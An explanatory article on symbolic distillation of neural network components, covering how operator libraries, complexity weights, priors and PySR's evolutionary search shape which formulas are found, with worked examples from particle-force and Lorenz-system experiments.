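# Operator libraries in symbolic regression for distilling neural network components

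## What it means to distill part of a network into a formula

Symbolic distillation describes part of a trained neural network with a short mathematical formula. A researcher picks the part, records its inputs and outputs, and runs a computer search for a formula that maps the inputs to the outputs. Much of the work so far comes from physics, where the weights of a network that predicts particle motion well may encode a usable force law. The search builds formulas from a list of operations, such as addition, division or sine, that the researcher usually chooses beforehand, so the list limits which formulas it can find.

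### Networks and their components

A neural network is a function made by composing simpler functions, called layers. The first layer turns the input x, a list of numbers, into another list, the second layer transforms that list, and so on, so the whole network computes f(x) = f_L(…f_2(f_1(x))…). In the simplest design, the multilayer perceptron, a layer multiplies its input by a matrix of weights W, adds a list of constants b, and passes each resulting number through a fixed function of one variable, called the activation. A common activation is ReLU(z) = max(0, z), which keeps positive numbers and turns negative ones into zero. Training adjusts W and b in every layer until the network's output fits the data, so nobody chooses the function that any single layer ends up computing.

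A component is any part of such a network with definite inputs and outputs, such as one layer, a few consecutive layers, or a small subnetwork. Some network designs make certain components natural targets for distillation. In a graph neural network for particles, each particle is a node, and a subnetwork called the message function takes the features of two particles (position, velocity, charge, mass) and returns a short list of numbers called the message. The network adds up the messages that reach a particle, and a second subnetwork, the node function, computes that particle's acceleration from the sum. This resembles Newtonian mechanics, with messages corresponding to forces and their sum to the net force. *Discovering Symbolic Models from Deep Learning with Inductive Biases* (Cranmer, Sanchez-Gonzalez et al., 2020) bases its method on this resemblance.

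### The four steps

1. Choose a component.
2. Run the network on sample data and record the component's inputs and outputs.
3. Search for a formula that reproduces the outputs from the inputs.
4. Put the formula in the component's place and run the network with it.

In *SymTorch*, Tan, Soubki and Cranmer (2026) turned these steps into a software package that wraps any part of a network written in PyTorch, a standard library for neural networks. They recorded 5,000 examples for their particle experiments. A component with several outputs needs a separate search for each output. Once a formula replaces the component, the rest of the network can continue training while the formula stays fixed.

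The 2020 framework begins with the design of a network whose parts have separate jobs, which makes the later formula search much smaller. Suppose the quantity of interest is f applied to a sum of g's, with both functions unknown and a billion candidate formulas for each. A search on the raw data has to consider 10^18 pairs of candidates. If a network has already learned f and g as separate components, two searches of a billion candidates each are enough. Tan and colleagues report that a direct search on their particle data fails to recover the forces. The same reduction motivates *Rediscovering orbital mechanics with machine learning* (2022), in which a graph network first learned to simulate 30 years of motion of the Sun, planets and large moons. The formula search then dealt only with the part of the network that represented the force.

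### Searching for a formula

Ordinary regression fixes the form of an equation, say a + bx, and fits the constants. Symbolic regression leaves both the form and the constants free. Most programs represent a candidate formula as an expression tree, with operators at the branching points and input variables or constants at the ends. The tree of 3x + sin(x) is

```
      +
     / \
    ×   sin
   / \    \
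  3   x    x
```

The operators come from the operator library, the set of operations and functions the search may use. Here {+, ×, sin} would be enough. A library's closure is the set of all functions that can be built by combining its operators with the inputs and constants finitely many times. The library is usually fixed, but *MorphingNet* (Gao, Yi and Sun, 2026) trains the shape of each function as a continuous parameter and introduces elementary functions only afterwards, to tidy up the result.

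A formula's complexity is its size. Cranmer (2023), in *Interpretable Machine Learning for Science with PySR and SymbolicRegression.jl*, measures it by default as the number of nodes in the formula's expression tree, so 3x + sin(x) has a complexity of 6. Users can give some operators more weight. SymTorch gives sine a weight of 3 by default, which raises the complexity of the same formula to 8.

A longer formula can nearly always fit better, so the search keeps a list. A formula belongs on the Pareto front if no other formula found so far is at least as short and at least as accurate, and strictly better on one of the two. Take noiseless data from 3x + sin(x), with x spread evenly between −π and π, and the library {+, ×, sin}. An ideal search would end with this front, counting every node as 1:

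| Complexity | Formula | Mean squared error |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | x | 17.7 |
| 3 | 3.30x | 0.196 |
| 6 | 3x + sin(x) | 0 |

The table omits sizes 2, 4 and 5 because no formula of those sizes has a lower error than the best shorter one. The slope in the middle row is 3.30 rather than 3 because the best straight line also fits part of the sine term. To choose one formula from the front, many programs use a selection score equal to the drop in the logarithm of the error per added unit of complexity. Using this score here selects the last row.

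Researchers search for the formula with three families of methods. Evolutionary programs such as PySR keep populations of expression trees, alter and recombine them at random, and favour those that are accurate for their size. AI Feynman, published by Silviu-Marian Udrescu and Max Tegmark in 2020, first looks for properties such as symmetry that let it split the problem into smaller ones, then searches. Kolmogorov-Arnold networks have a learned function of one variable on each connection, and the researcher replaces each function with the one from a library that matches it most closely after shifting and scaling.

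### Two meanings of "the true function"

In reports that distillation found "the true function", the phrase can mean either the law that generated the training data or the function that the component computes. The two differ even when the network is very good.

Take an attractive force that falls off as 1/r², and a network with two ReLU units that matches it exactly at r = 1, 2 and 3:

g(r) = 1.75 − 0.75·max(0, r) + 0.611·max(0, r − 2)

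Between those points, g is linear. At r = 1.5, the law gives 0.444 and the network gives 0.625. At r = 5, beyond the data, the law gives 0.04 and the network gives −0.167, so the network predicts repulsion where the law predicts attraction.

A real network has hundreds of units and bends far more often, which shrinks the gap but does not close it. *Exactness at Inference* (Rocha, Dutra and colleagues, 2026) bounds the error of a straight piece of width h that meets a curve at both ends by h²/8 times the largest second derivative on the piece. For 1/r² the second derivative is 6/r⁴, so a piece of width 0.1 starting at r = 1 is off by at most 0.0075, under one percent of the force there. Training also does not usually place the pieces as well as possible. In the paper's experiments on the curve x², the trained networks' largest errors were between 1.3 and 14.9 times the minimum for their number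 of pieces.

Outside the training range, the two functions soon diverge, because an inverse-square law is not linear anywhere, while a ReLU network's predictions become almost perfectly linear just beyond the data, along any direction from the origin. In *How Neural Networks Extrapolate*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2020) proved this linearity for two-layer networks under idealized training and observed it in experiments with deeper ones.

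Any ReLU component has an exact formula in a library containing addition, multiplication and max, because those are the network's own operations. The textbook *Mathematical theory of deep learning* (2024) shows more generally that ReLU networks compute exactly the continuous piecewise linear functions, each of which equals a finite maximum of minimums of linear functions with constants added. But the exact formula can be very long. The message function in Tan and colleagues' particle experiments takes 12 numbers and has three hidden layers of 300 ReLU units. Written as an expression tree, a single output has about 1.4 billion nodes, because the tree repeats every earlier unit wherever a later one uses it. Listing the linear pieces instead may not be any shorter, since their number can grow exponentially with depth, as the survey *When Deep Learning Meets Polyhedral Theory* (2023) explains.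 By comparison, the formula that PySR selected for one such output, in a network trained on data from an inverse-square force, has a complexity of 18, counting the distance r as a ready-made input.

Distillation means finding a short formula that approximates the component's function, with some error allowed. That error may arise because the network only approximates the law, or because the formula misses something the network computes, and the size of the error alone doesn't show which.

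Physicists mostly want the law behind the data, and their procedures favour finding it over describing the network. After the replacement, Cranmer and colleagues fit the formula's constants again, this time to the original data, which pulls the formula away from the network and towards whatever generated the data. They tested this on simulated clumps of dark matter, predicting how dense each clump's surroundings are, and held back the densest fifth of the clumps. The network's average error was 0.063 on the training data and 0.142 on the held-back clumps, while the formula's was 0.081 and 0.089. This is a good result for physics, but it means the formula describes the network poorly on the dense clumps, because it is accurate where the network is not. *DeSyR* (Niu, Guo and colleagues, 2026) goes further in the same direction. It works with networks that approximate solutions of known differential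 equations, takes only the form of the formula and starting values for its constants from the network, and uses the equations to determine the constants, so that the network's errors do not carry over.

A component's function can also differ from the law because it computes a different quantity. Some of the force laws that Tan and colleagues recovered lack the receiving particle's mass, because the message function could compute accelerations instead of forces without changing the network's predictions.

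A network may not contain a law to extract. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) trained a transformer, the design behind most language models, on simulated planetary orbits until its predictions accounted for more than 99.99 percent of the variation in held-out positions. They then trained it further to output the gravitational force and ran PySR on its outputs for five samples of solar systems. This produced five different formulas, all wrong. One of them, cos(cos(2.19m₁)), does not contain the distance. Vafa and colleagues conclude that the transformer relies on piecemeal rules that change from sample to sample. That seems right as far as it goes, but certainty about any one of the five formulas would be misplaced, because a symbolic search always returns a formula, even when the function it is fitting has no short form.

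### Why a recovered formula still needs testing

A formula from the Pareto front is a hypothesis about what the component computes. The evidence for it is agreement on the recorded inputs, which can be weaker than it looks. In the small example above, 3.30x has no sine term but still accounts for 99.5 percent of the variance in the data.

For other kinds of simplified replacement, a close match on familiar data is also a poor guide to the match elsewhere. *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models* (2023) reports experiments that replaced parts of trained models with simpler versions, for instance by keeping only the main directions of variation in an internal representation. The simplified models behaved much like the originals on familiar data but diverged from them on unfamiliar data, where they often did worse. The dark matter formula also diverged from its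 network on unfamiliar data, but it did better than the network.

Even a formula that matched a component perfectly would describe only which function the component computes, not how it computes it, because different procedures can compute the same function. For example, x + x and 2x agree for every x, though one adds and the other multiplies. Similarly, a ReLU network that closely follows 1/r² never performs a division. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on the internal mechanisms of networks, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) use the name "interpretability gap" for the distance between what models do and what people understand about how they do it.

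*Position* (2026), a paper on the study of training dynamics, argues that interpretability claims should be treated as scientific hypotheses, which must predict when a model will generalize and when it will fail. A distilled formula makes such predictions easily, since anyone can evaluate it at new inputs and compare the results with the component's outputs, or run the whole network with the formula in the component's place. For the two-unit network above, one recorded output at r = 5 would be enough to reject 1/r² as a formula for what the network computes, even though 1/r² is the exact law behind its data.

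## What a library can express and what each operator costs

An operator missing from the library can sometimes be built from the others. With sine and addition but no cosine, a search can still express cos(x) as sin(x + 1.571), because it fits constants freely. The only drawback is that the formula has four nodes instead of two. The library therefore determines which functions have short formulas as well as which can be expressed at all. Length matters a great deal because searches favour short formulas and rarely reach long ones.

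### Building an absent operator from others

| Absent operator | Replacement | Nodes with the operator | Nodes without it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| cos(x) | sin(x + 1.571) | 2 | 4 |
| √x | exp(0.5·log(x)) | 2 | 5 |
| x·y | ((x + y)² − (x − y)²)/4 | 3 | 11 |

The replacement for the square root fails at x = 0, where the logarithm is undefined. The replacement for the product is longer than necessary, because a library with division can also express it as x/(1/y), which has five nodes.

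Such routes can be hard to spot. *All elementary functions from a single operator* (Odrzywołek, 2026) includes the exercise of computing −x using only "add 1", "subtract 1" and "take the reciprocal". The answer is 1 + 1/(1/(1 + 1/x) − 1). Sums, differences and reciprocals can also produce multiplication, though they look too weak for it. *Diversity of EML-type operators* (Odrzywołek, 2026) cites Hua's identity, a²b = a − 1/(1/a + 1/(1/b − a)).

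Other functions cannot be expressed at any length. A search limited to x, constants, addition and multiplication can build only polynomials, so it cannot build 1/x. The recorded data may not reveal this, because a long enough polynomial passes through any finite set of points on the curve 1/x. Antonov, Bäck and colleagues (2024), in *A Functional Analysis Approach to Symbolic Regression*, treat two functions as the same if they agree on every training point, since the search cannot tell them apart. But the polynomial is longer than 1/x and has errors between and beyond the recorded points.

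### Counting the formulas

Adding an operator makes the search larger. Suppose there are two leaf symbols, x and y, along with u operators that take one argument and b operators that take two. Let N(n) be the number of expression trees with n nodes. Then N(1) = 2, N(2) = 2u, and for larger n

N(n) = u·N(n−1) + b·[N(1)·N(n−2) + N(2)·N(n−3) + … + N(n−2)·N(1)]

The first term counts trees with a one-argument operator at the top and n − 1 nodes below it. The bracket counts the ways to divide n − 1 nodes between the two branches of a two-argument operator.

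| Nodes | Trees from {+, ×} | Trees from {+, ×, inverse, sine, exp} |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 2 | 2 |
| 3 | 8 | 26 |
| 5 | 64 | 658 |
| 7 | 640 | 20,458 |
| 9 | 7,168 | 707,746 |

Three extra operators multiply the count by 10 at five nodes and by 99 at nine.

The count includes duplicates. The eight three-node trees in the smaller library compute only six different functions, because x + y equals y + x and xy equals yx. As trees grow, duplicates come to make up most of the total. Bartlett, Desmond and Ferreira (2022), in *Exhaustive Symbolic Regression*, generated every formula of up to ten nodes from one variable, free constants, reciprocals, powers and the four arithmetic operations. They found 5.2 million valid trees but only 134,234 distinct functions. Desmond (2026), in *Exhaustive Symbolic Integration*, removed more duplicates by comparing formulas numerically at 60 random points,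 also dropped formulas without x, and had 77,053 left.

The count also treats a constant as a single symbol, although the search has to find its value. Bartlett and colleagues had to fit constants in 119,861 of their functions, and in their test cases they started each fit from up to 30 random points to avoid poor solutions.

An operator can enlarge the search even when it adds nothing to the closure. Desmond compared a library of arithmetic, powers, reciprocals and logarithms with a larger one that also has square root, square and exp. The smaller library can already build all three, as x^0.5, x² and 2.718^x. Yet the number of distinct functions of up to eight nodes rises from 21,214 to 222,838, because many functions that needed at least nine nodes now fit into eight. These shorter expressions are a reason to include redundant operators, and Bartlett and colleagues do so on purpose. However,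 *(Exhaustive) Symbolic Regression and model selection by minimum description length* (2025) points out that adding operators reduces the maximum expression size that a search can cover completely. For the larger library at nine nodes, removing duplicates from 56 million candidate trees took Desmond several days on tens of processor cores.

### One operator for everything

At the other extreme is a library with a single operator. Odrzywołek found by computer search that

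eml(x, y) = exp(x) − ln(y)

together with the constant 1, generates every function on a scientific calculator, including arithmetic, roots, trigonometric functions and their inverses. The exponential is eml(x, 1), since ln(1) = 0. The logarithm takes three steps:

1. eml(1, x) = e − ln(x)
2. eml(e − ln(x), 1) = exp(e − ln(x)) = e^e/x
3. eml(1, e^e/x) = e − (e − ln(x)) = ln(x)

ln(x) can be written as eml(1, eml(eml(1, x), 1)), which has seven nodes. By Odrzywołek's count, the shortest form of −x has 15 nodes, x·y has 17 and x + y has 19, while the trees for trigonometric functions are too large to print.

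Formulas get this long because a library with few symbols has few short trees. One two-argument operator and two leaf symbols give 16 trees of five nodes, compared with 658 for the five-operator library above, so most functions need larger trees. With leaves 1, x and y, there are 287 million eml trees of 19 nodes, and an exhaustive search would have to go through them to be sure of finding x + y. With {+, ×} and the same leaves, x + y is one of 18 trees of three nodes.

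One advantage of a uniform tree is that gradient descent can train it like a neural network. Odrzywołek made every input of every eml node a weighted mixture of 1, the variables and the output of the node below, trained the weights, and then pushed them towards 0 or 1 until a definite formula remained. From random starting weights, this recovered the target formula in all runs at depth 2 (two eml nodes on the longest path), in about 25 percent at depths 3 and 4, and in under 1 percent at depth 5. It failed in all 448 attempts at depth 6, and multiplication needs depth 8. When training started from the correct weights with some noise added, it returned to them every time, even at depths 5 and 6, so the difficulty is in finding the exact solution from a random start.

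The result also depends on allowing complex numbers inside the formula. As Odrzywołek explains in the follow-up, Hardy proved that real-valued exponentials, logarithms and arithmetic cannot produce sin(x), because sine keeps oscillating as x grows. A search that works in real numbers can therefore express sine only if its library includes sine or another function that oscillates forever.

Approximation is a weaker goal than exact recovery. *EML Trees Are Universal Approximators* (2026) proves that eml trees with adjustable constants can approximate any function in a broad class to any desired accuracy, by building increasingly fine polynomial approximations. Such a tree may predict well, but it is hardly a short, readable formula.

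### Expressible and recoverable formulas

It is natural to expect that a structure able to express more formulas will also recover more of them. Gupta and LaGrow (2026), in *Architecture-Induced Recoverability Bias in Differentiable Symbolic Regression*, tested this on trees of depth 3, in more than 12,000 training runs overall. They compared three structures that differ in where the inputs can enter. One, here called the open structure, admits x at every node and y only at the leaves. A leaf-only structure admits both inputs only at the leaves, and a hybrid admits them at the top node as well. The open structure can express everything that the leaf-only structure can, and more. Two of the targets, in ordinary notation, gave these recovery rates:

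| Target | Open structure | Leaf-only structure |
| --- | --- | --- |
| e^e/(e^y − ln(x)) | 100% | 17% |
| e − e^x + ln(y) | 0% | 99.6% |

The more expressive structure never found a formula that the less expressive one found almost every time. In 3,776 attempts, none of the three structures recovered a target whose tree has two equally deep branches. The leaf-only structure can express more at depth 4 than at depth 3, but in a limited test at depth 4, its recovery rate on targets like the one in the second row fell from 99.6 to 0.8 percent.

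In a set of 5,376 runs, 77 percent fitted the data closely while the weights were still mixtures, but only 32 percent survived the final rounding to a definite formula. Gupta and LaGrow also point to an imbalance in eml. Its slope is e^a with respect to the first input a, which grows quickly with a, and −1/b with respect to the second input b, which shrinks towards zero as b grows, so some weights get a much stronger training signal than others. They present the imbalance as a correlate of failure rather than a proven cause.

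The open structure and the leaf-only structure started from different kinds of random weights, which may explain some of the difference in their results. When Gupta and LaGrow gave the leaf-only structure the open structure's kind of starting weights, in a test with a different operator, its recovery rate fell from 84 percent to zero. Either way, training did not always find a formula that the structure could express.

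Their remedy is to train several structures and keep the formula with the lowest error on held-out data. On the three configurations where they could test this, recovery rose from 34 to 50 percent. This cannot recover formulas that no structure contains, which at depth 3 include Shannon's formula for channel capacity because it requires a sum. These experiments all used gradient descent on fixed trees, so the recovery rates may not carry over to evolutionary programs, which change the tree itself.

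### Functions that are not elementary

Some functions have no finite formula in any library of standard operations. Conrad's *Impossibility theorems for elementary integration* defines an elementary function as one built in finitely many steps from x and complex constants. Each step may use arithmetic, take an exponential or a logarithm, or solve a polynomial equation whose coefficients come from earlier steps. Trigonometric functions are elementary because they can be written using complex exponentials.

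The error function does not qualify. It is the area under a bell curve, erf(x) = (2/√π)·∫₀ˣ e^(−t²) dt. A theorem of Liouville's implies that this integral is elementary only if some ratio of polynomials R satisfies

R′ − 2xR = 1

No such R exists. If R became infinite at some point, R′ would grow faster than R there, and 2xR could not cancel it. So R would have to be a polynomial. But then 2xR would have a higher degree than R′, so the left side could not equal the constant 1.

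Odrzywołek's title uses "elementary" in a narrower sense than Conrad does. Odrzywołek acknowledges that eml cannot express a solution x of x⁵ − x + z = 0 as a function of z, although that function is elementary by Conrad's definition. *Inexpressibility in Exp-Minus-Log* (Carney, 2026) identifies the numbers eml can express as exactly the smallest set that contains 1 and is closed under the four arithmetic operations, exp and log.

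None of these limits is a hard barrier for a search program, because a researcher can add the missing function to the library. PySR's *Operators* documentation page lists erf and the gamma function among the ready-made operators, and with erf in the library, erf(x) takes two nodes. Without it, a search may return an approximation such as the four-node formula tanh(1.2x), which stays within 0.02 of erf(x) for every x.

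Even when every function involved is elementary, integrating or differentiating a short formula can produce a long one. This matters for force laws because many forces are derivatives of a potential energy, and a library with a short formula for the potential may not have one for the force. Desmond generated all functions of up to nine nodes from a library with powers, roots and exponentials, and found that only 2.9 percent had a derivative in the same set. Adding the logarithm to the library raised this to 8.3 percent.

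### Weights and priors

A researcher can penalize an operator without removing it. SymTorch's default weight of 3 for sine doesn't change which formulas the library can express, but it can change which one the program selects. One example uses the earlier data from 3x + sin(x), now with measurement noise of standard deviation 0.01. Going from x to 3.30x lowers the logarithm of the error by 4.50 and adds two units of complexity, for a selection score of 2.25. Going on to 3x + sin(x) lowers it by another 7.58. If sine has a weight of 1, that step adds three units and scores 2.53, so the program selects the true formula. If sine has a weight of 3, the step adds five units and scores 1.52, so the program selects the straight line.

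A prior expresses the same kind of preference by assigning each formula a probability before the search uses any data. *Priors For Symbolic Regression* (Bartlett, Desmond and Ferreira, 2023) examines one prior that gives a formula with k nodes and n different symbols a penalty of k·ln(n), and each unit of penalty divides the probability by e. The formula √x has two nodes and two symbols, so its penalty is 1.39. Its replacement exp(c·log(x)) has five of each, so its penalty is 8.05. Without a square root in the library, the same function starts out about 780 times less probable, not counting the separate penalty for the constant.

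Other priors come from collections of known equations. *Bayesian Symbolic Regression with Entropic Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses operator frequencies from a catalogue of models of cosmic inflation, where multiplication has a frequency of 0.177, the exponential 0.021 and the square root 0.020. Frequencies alone cannot distinguish sin(sin(x₀ + x₁)) from sin(x₀) + sin(x₁), because both contain the same symbols the same number of times. A physicist would expect the second far more often. Bartlett and colleagues therefore make an operator's probability depend on the operators above it in the expression tree. *Parsing the Language of Expression* (2025) has priors of this kind for particular scientific fields.

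Such a prior can also keep the search away from reasonable formulas that the collection lacks, as the survey *Are you sure?* (2026) warns. This is a bigger worry in distillation than in ordinary data fitting. Known physics equations are a sensible guide to the law behind the data, but a trained subnetwork need not compute functions that look like them. *Probabilistic Symbolic Regression for Equation Discovery via Operator-Induced and Regularized Symbolic Forests* (Roy, Dey and colleagues, 2025) avoids the problem by learning the operator weights from the data being fitted.

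The library is a severe prior because it gives every formula outside its closure zero probability. *Optimal Inflationary Potentials* (2023) recommends running the search with several libraries and comparing the Pareto fronts.

### Operators with restricted domains

Logarithms, square roots and division have no real value for some inputs, and a search will constantly try those inputs. PySR lets these operators return "not a number". According to its documentation, the search then tends to prefer formulas that avoid invalid values on the training data. Such a formula can still fail on other inputs once it has replaced the component inside the network. For example, a formula containing log(x − 0.5) can work on recorded inputs that all exceed 0.6 but fail at x = 0.3.

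The alternative is a protected operator, an altered version that has a value everywhere, such as log|x| for log(x). The program behind Desmond's counts protects logarithms, square roots and powers by taking the absolute value of their arguments. Protection changes the closure. For example, exp(log(x)) equals x for positive inputs, but with the protected logarithm it becomes |x|, which has a kink at zero, so the library can express an absolute value even if that operator isn't listed. Protection also creates duplicates. Desmond's numerical check removed about 30 percent of the functions from the largest library with exp and log, mostly because logarithms and absolute values combine in many equivalent ways, compared with about 4 percent from the library with sine and cosine.

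Even an operator's value at a single point can matter. Some eml formulas rely on ln(0) being minus infinity. The proof checker Lean requires every function to have a value everywhere and sets ln(0) to 0, and Odrzywołek reports that this breaks the straightforward version of the construction.

### Input features as hidden operators

Researchers often compute new inputs from the raw variables before the search starts, and each one works like an extra operator. The distance between two particles in a plane is r = √((x₁ − x₂)² + (y₁ − y₂)²), which takes ten nodes when built from coordinates and one when supplied as an input. The horizontal part of an inverse-square force is proportional to (x₁ − x₂)/r³, which takes 15 nodes from raw coordinates and four when x₁ − x₂ and r are both supplied. The complexity-18 formula that PySR selected in the particle experiments had r as a supplied input. Building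 r from coordinates would add nine nodes each time it appears in the formula.

Supplying a transformed input is less flexible than adding the operator to the library. If a researcher supplies the logarithm of a person's age, the search can use that value even without a log operator, but it cannot take the logarithm of anything else. If the age itself is not also an input, the search needs exp to recover it.

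Extra inputs also enlarge the search. With {+, ×}, a third leaf symbol raises the number of five-node trees from 64 to 216. This is one reason to choose inputs carefully. According to Roy and colleagues, scientists typically use domain knowledge to choose the features before the search begins. The complexity of the final formula does not reflect this choice, so two complexities are comparable only if the searches had the same inputs and operators. The choice of inputs can also exclude some formulas. For example, a search given r instead of the coordinates cannot return a force that depends on direction, whatever operators it has.

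## Evolutionary search on a component's inputs and outputs

The exhaustive searches described above stop at about ten nodes. PySR evolves its formulas through random changes and by default allows a complexity of up to 30. With two inputs, a symbol for constants and the four arithmetic operations, there are about 10²² trees of 29 nodes, but a default run makes only a few million changes. The result therefore depends on which formulas the search reaches, as well as on which ones the library can express.

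### The search loop

The loop below follows the algorithm in Cranmer, with the current default settings from PySR's *API Reference*.

1. PySR creates 31 separate populations of 27 formulas. They start small, with three nodes, like 3.2 + x.
2. In each population, it draws 15 formulas at random and holds a tournament. The best formula wins with probability 0.982. Otherwise the program sets it aside and gives the next best the same chance, and so on.
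3. It copies the winner and mutates the copy, for example by turning a + into a ×. In about 2.6 percent of cases it crosses the winners of two tournaments instead, by swapping a branch of one tree with a branch of the other.
4. The new formula replaces the oldest one in the population.
5. After roughly a thousand such changes, the program simplifies formulas and fits their constants.
6. It updates the "hall of fame", a list of the most accurate formula found so far at each complexity, and copies some of these formulas back into the populations.

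Steps 2 to 6 repeat 100 times. The Pareto front consists of the formulas in the hall of fame that no shorter one matches or beats.

Replacing the oldest formula, rather than the worst, stops an early success from taking over a population. To maintain variety, PySR also multiplies each formula's error in the tournament by a factor that grows with the number of recent formulas of the same complexity. If a population fills up with 12-node formulas, they become less likely to win, which gives shorter and longer ones a better chance.

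The program simplifies formulas only occasionally because some useful formulas evolve from ones that look pointless. As Cranmer explains, x·x − x·x simplifies to 0, but one more mutation could turn it into x·x − x·y.

Constants need separate treatment because random changes rarely produce the right value. PySR adjusts them with a standard numerical method to reduce the error. By default, each formula has a 14 percent chance of this adjustment in each round, so a formula with the right form can lose its tournaments before PySR has fitted its constants.

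Populations exchange formulas mainly through the hall of fame, which supplies about 6 percent of each population per round. With more than 1,000 data points, PySR saves time by comparing formulas on small random batches. The default batch size is 256 for the 5,000 recorded examples in the particle experiments, but PySR evaluates a formula on the full data before adding it to the hall of fame. Two runs on the same data can return different fronts unless the researcher fixes the random seed and turns off parallel computation.

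### Where the library enters

Some mutations introduce operators from the library, while others only rearrange what a formula already contains. The shares below are based on the default weights, which the program adjusts for individual formulas.

| Mutation | Example | Share | Draws on the library |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Rotate part of the tree | (x + y)·z → x + y·z | 50% | no |
| Add an operator at the top or at a leaf | x + y → sin(x + y) | 29% | yes |
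| Delete an operator | sin(x) + y → x + y | 10% | no |
| Swap an operator for another | x + y → x·y | 3% | yes |
| Insert an operator in the middle | (x + y)·z → sin(x + y)·z | 0.1% | yes |
| Start again with a random formula | | under 0.01% | yes |
| Other small changes, or none | x − y → y − x | 7% | no |

About a third of mutations therefore use the library. Crossover never does, since it only moves operators already in the population. A swap replaces an operator with one that takes the same number of arguments, so sine can become exp but not +.

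A researcher can also restrict how operators combine. PySR checks these restrictions at every mutation and rejects any formula that breaks them. A nesting limit caps how many times one operator may appear inside another. Forbidding cosine inside cosine would have excluded cos(cos(2.19m₁)), one of the five wrong gravity formulas from the transformer experiment, but it would not have led the search to the right one.

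An argument limit caps the size of the expression inside an operator. If exponents can have only one node, the search cannot write x^(y + 1), but it can write the equivalent x·x^y. Other functions become impossible to express in any form. In their particle experiments, Tan and colleagues used addition, subtraction, multiplication, reciprocals, exp and log, and limited the arguments of exp and log to complexity 1. The search could still build exp(−r), as 1/exp(r), but it could not build exp(−0.4r) at any length. Such a limit changes the closure just as removing an operator does, so readers cannot tell from a list of operators alone what a search could have found.

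### Choosing one formula from the front

The selection score compares each formula j on the front with the next simpler one, j − 1:

score_j = −log(loss_j / loss_(j−1)) / (complexity_j − complexity_(j−1))

Here "loss" is the formula's error and the logarithm is natural. Cranmer and colleagues published two fronts that illustrate the score, both for a message component in a network trained on simulated particles. They found the formulas with Eureqa, an older closed-source evolutionary program. In the tables, Δx and Δy are the horizontal and vertical separations of two particles, r is the distance between them, and m₂ is the mass of the sending particle.

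For a force proportional to 1/r, the message should be m₂ times a weighted sum of Δx and Δy, divided by r². One power of r comes from the force and the other from the direction, since Δx/r is the horizontal part of the direction. These are the larger formulas on the front, with the scores worked out from the published mean absolute errors:

| Complexity | Formula | Error | Score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
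| 10 | −15.6m₂Δx/r² | 7.93 | 0.68 |
| 12 | (Δy − 15.6m₂Δx)/r² | 6.96 | 0.07 |
| 14 | (10.7Δy − 15.5m₂Δx)/r² | 2.48 | 0.52 |
| 16 | (4.59m₂Δy − 15.5m₂Δx)/r² | 0.466 | 0.84 |
| 18 | (4.55m₂Δy − 15.5m₂Δx)/r² − 0.238 | 0.42 | 0.05 |
| 20 | (4.58m₂Δy − Δx − 15.2m₂Δx)/r² − 0.227 | 0.38 | 0.05 |

Going from complexity 14 to 16 divides the error by 5.3, for a score of log(5.3)/2 = 0.84. After that the error barely falls, and selecting by score gives the correct law.

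The front for the 1/r² force is less clear. The correct message now has r³ in the denominator.

| Complexity | Formula | Error | Score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 8 | −184Δy/r² | 913.8 | 0.25 |
| 12 | −142m₂Δy/r³ | 160.3 | 0.435 |
| 14 | (2.78 − 152m₂Δy)/r³ | 131.4 | 0.10 |
| 16 | (31.6Δx − 152m₂Δy)/r³ | 69.4 | 0.32 |
| 18 | (3.61 + 20.9Δx − 154m₂Δy)/r³ | 42.3 | 0.25 |
| 20 | (6.07 + 19.9m₂Δx − 154m₂Δy)/r³ | 18.4 | 0.416 |
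| 22 | 0.162 + (5.62 + 20.3m₂Δx − 153m₂Δy)/r³ | 18.0 | 0.01 |

The score is slightly higher at complexity 12 than at complexity 20. According to the caption, the paper marks the row with the largest fractional drop as the best model, and by that rule the best model is the one at 12. This formula has the right power of r and the right mass, but it lacks the Δx term, and its error is almost nine times that of the formula at 20. The score measures how steeply the error falls at each step, not how much error is left. It also depends on which neighbouring formulas the search found. Without the formula at 18, the score at 20 would have been 0.33.

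Current versions of PySR handle this case better. By default, they consider only formulas whose error is at most 1.5 times the lowest on the front, and choose the one with the highest score. On the 1/r² front, only complexities 20 and 22 qualify, so the rule selects 20. On the 1/r front, it still selects 16, but a different error measure could change that. The error at 16 is 1.23 times the lowest on the full front. PySR normally uses squared errors. If squaring the errors also squared this ratio, it would be 1.51, so the formula at 16 would miss the cutoff and the rule would select the one at 18, which is the same law with a small constant added.

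Tan and colleagues give the plain score in their paper, but SymTorch's code uses the formula that PySR selects, so the cutoff applies by default. Both rules select the same formula from the front they print for a 1/r² force. Two formulas on that front are nearly tied under the plain score, with 0.34 at complexity 16 and 0.35 at complexity 18. The formula at complexity 16 gives Δx and Δy equal weights and has twice the error of the one at 18.

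### From component to formula and back

SymTorch records a component's inputs and outputs with a hook, a function that PyTorch calls whenever the component runs. If the researcher has supplied computed inputs such as r, SymTorch stores the calculation and repeats it whenever the formula runs inside the network.

Replacing the component with a formula removes it from the computation, which can save time and memory, as Tan and colleagues show with layers of a small language model. The researcher can choose how complex the formula for each output should be, and can restore the original component later. During further training, gradients pass through the fixed formula, so the layers before it can adapt too.

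Tan and colleagues tested this further training on the Lorenz system, three equations whose solutions are chaotic. They turned its three variables into ten observations with a random linear map. A network had to compress these to three numbers, predict how those numbers change, and map the prediction back to ten. The component was the part that predicts the change, and PySR searched for its three formulas with {+, −, ×}, which is enough to express the Lorenz equations exactly.

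On held-out data from the training trajectory, the mean squared error was 8.2 for the original network, 15.7 with the formulas in place, and 12.7 after further training of the compression step. All three are small next to the data's variance of about 8,600. On 200 trajectories with new starting points, both versions with formulas had much lower errors than the original network.

Even so, the search did not recover the Lorenz equations. Those equations contain no products of more than two variables, and a linear change of coordinates cannot introduce any, but two of the three formulas have cubic terms. The library contained every operator needed to write the equations, so the cubic terms must come from the network's errors, the search, or both.

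A network can also supply data the researcher lacks. In another experiment, Tan and colleagues trained networks on only ten data points, with a penalty for violating a known differential equation. PySR then fitted formulas to the networks' predictions and recovered the exact solutions for heat flow, a travelling wave and a damped oscillator.

When a component is too complicated for one short formula, SymTorch can fit a formula that holds only near a chosen input. By default, it uses the 10 nearest recorded examples and 100 random points around the input. On eight datasets, these local formulas matched the network more closely than LIME, a common method that fits a linear approximation.

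### Default libraries and custom operators

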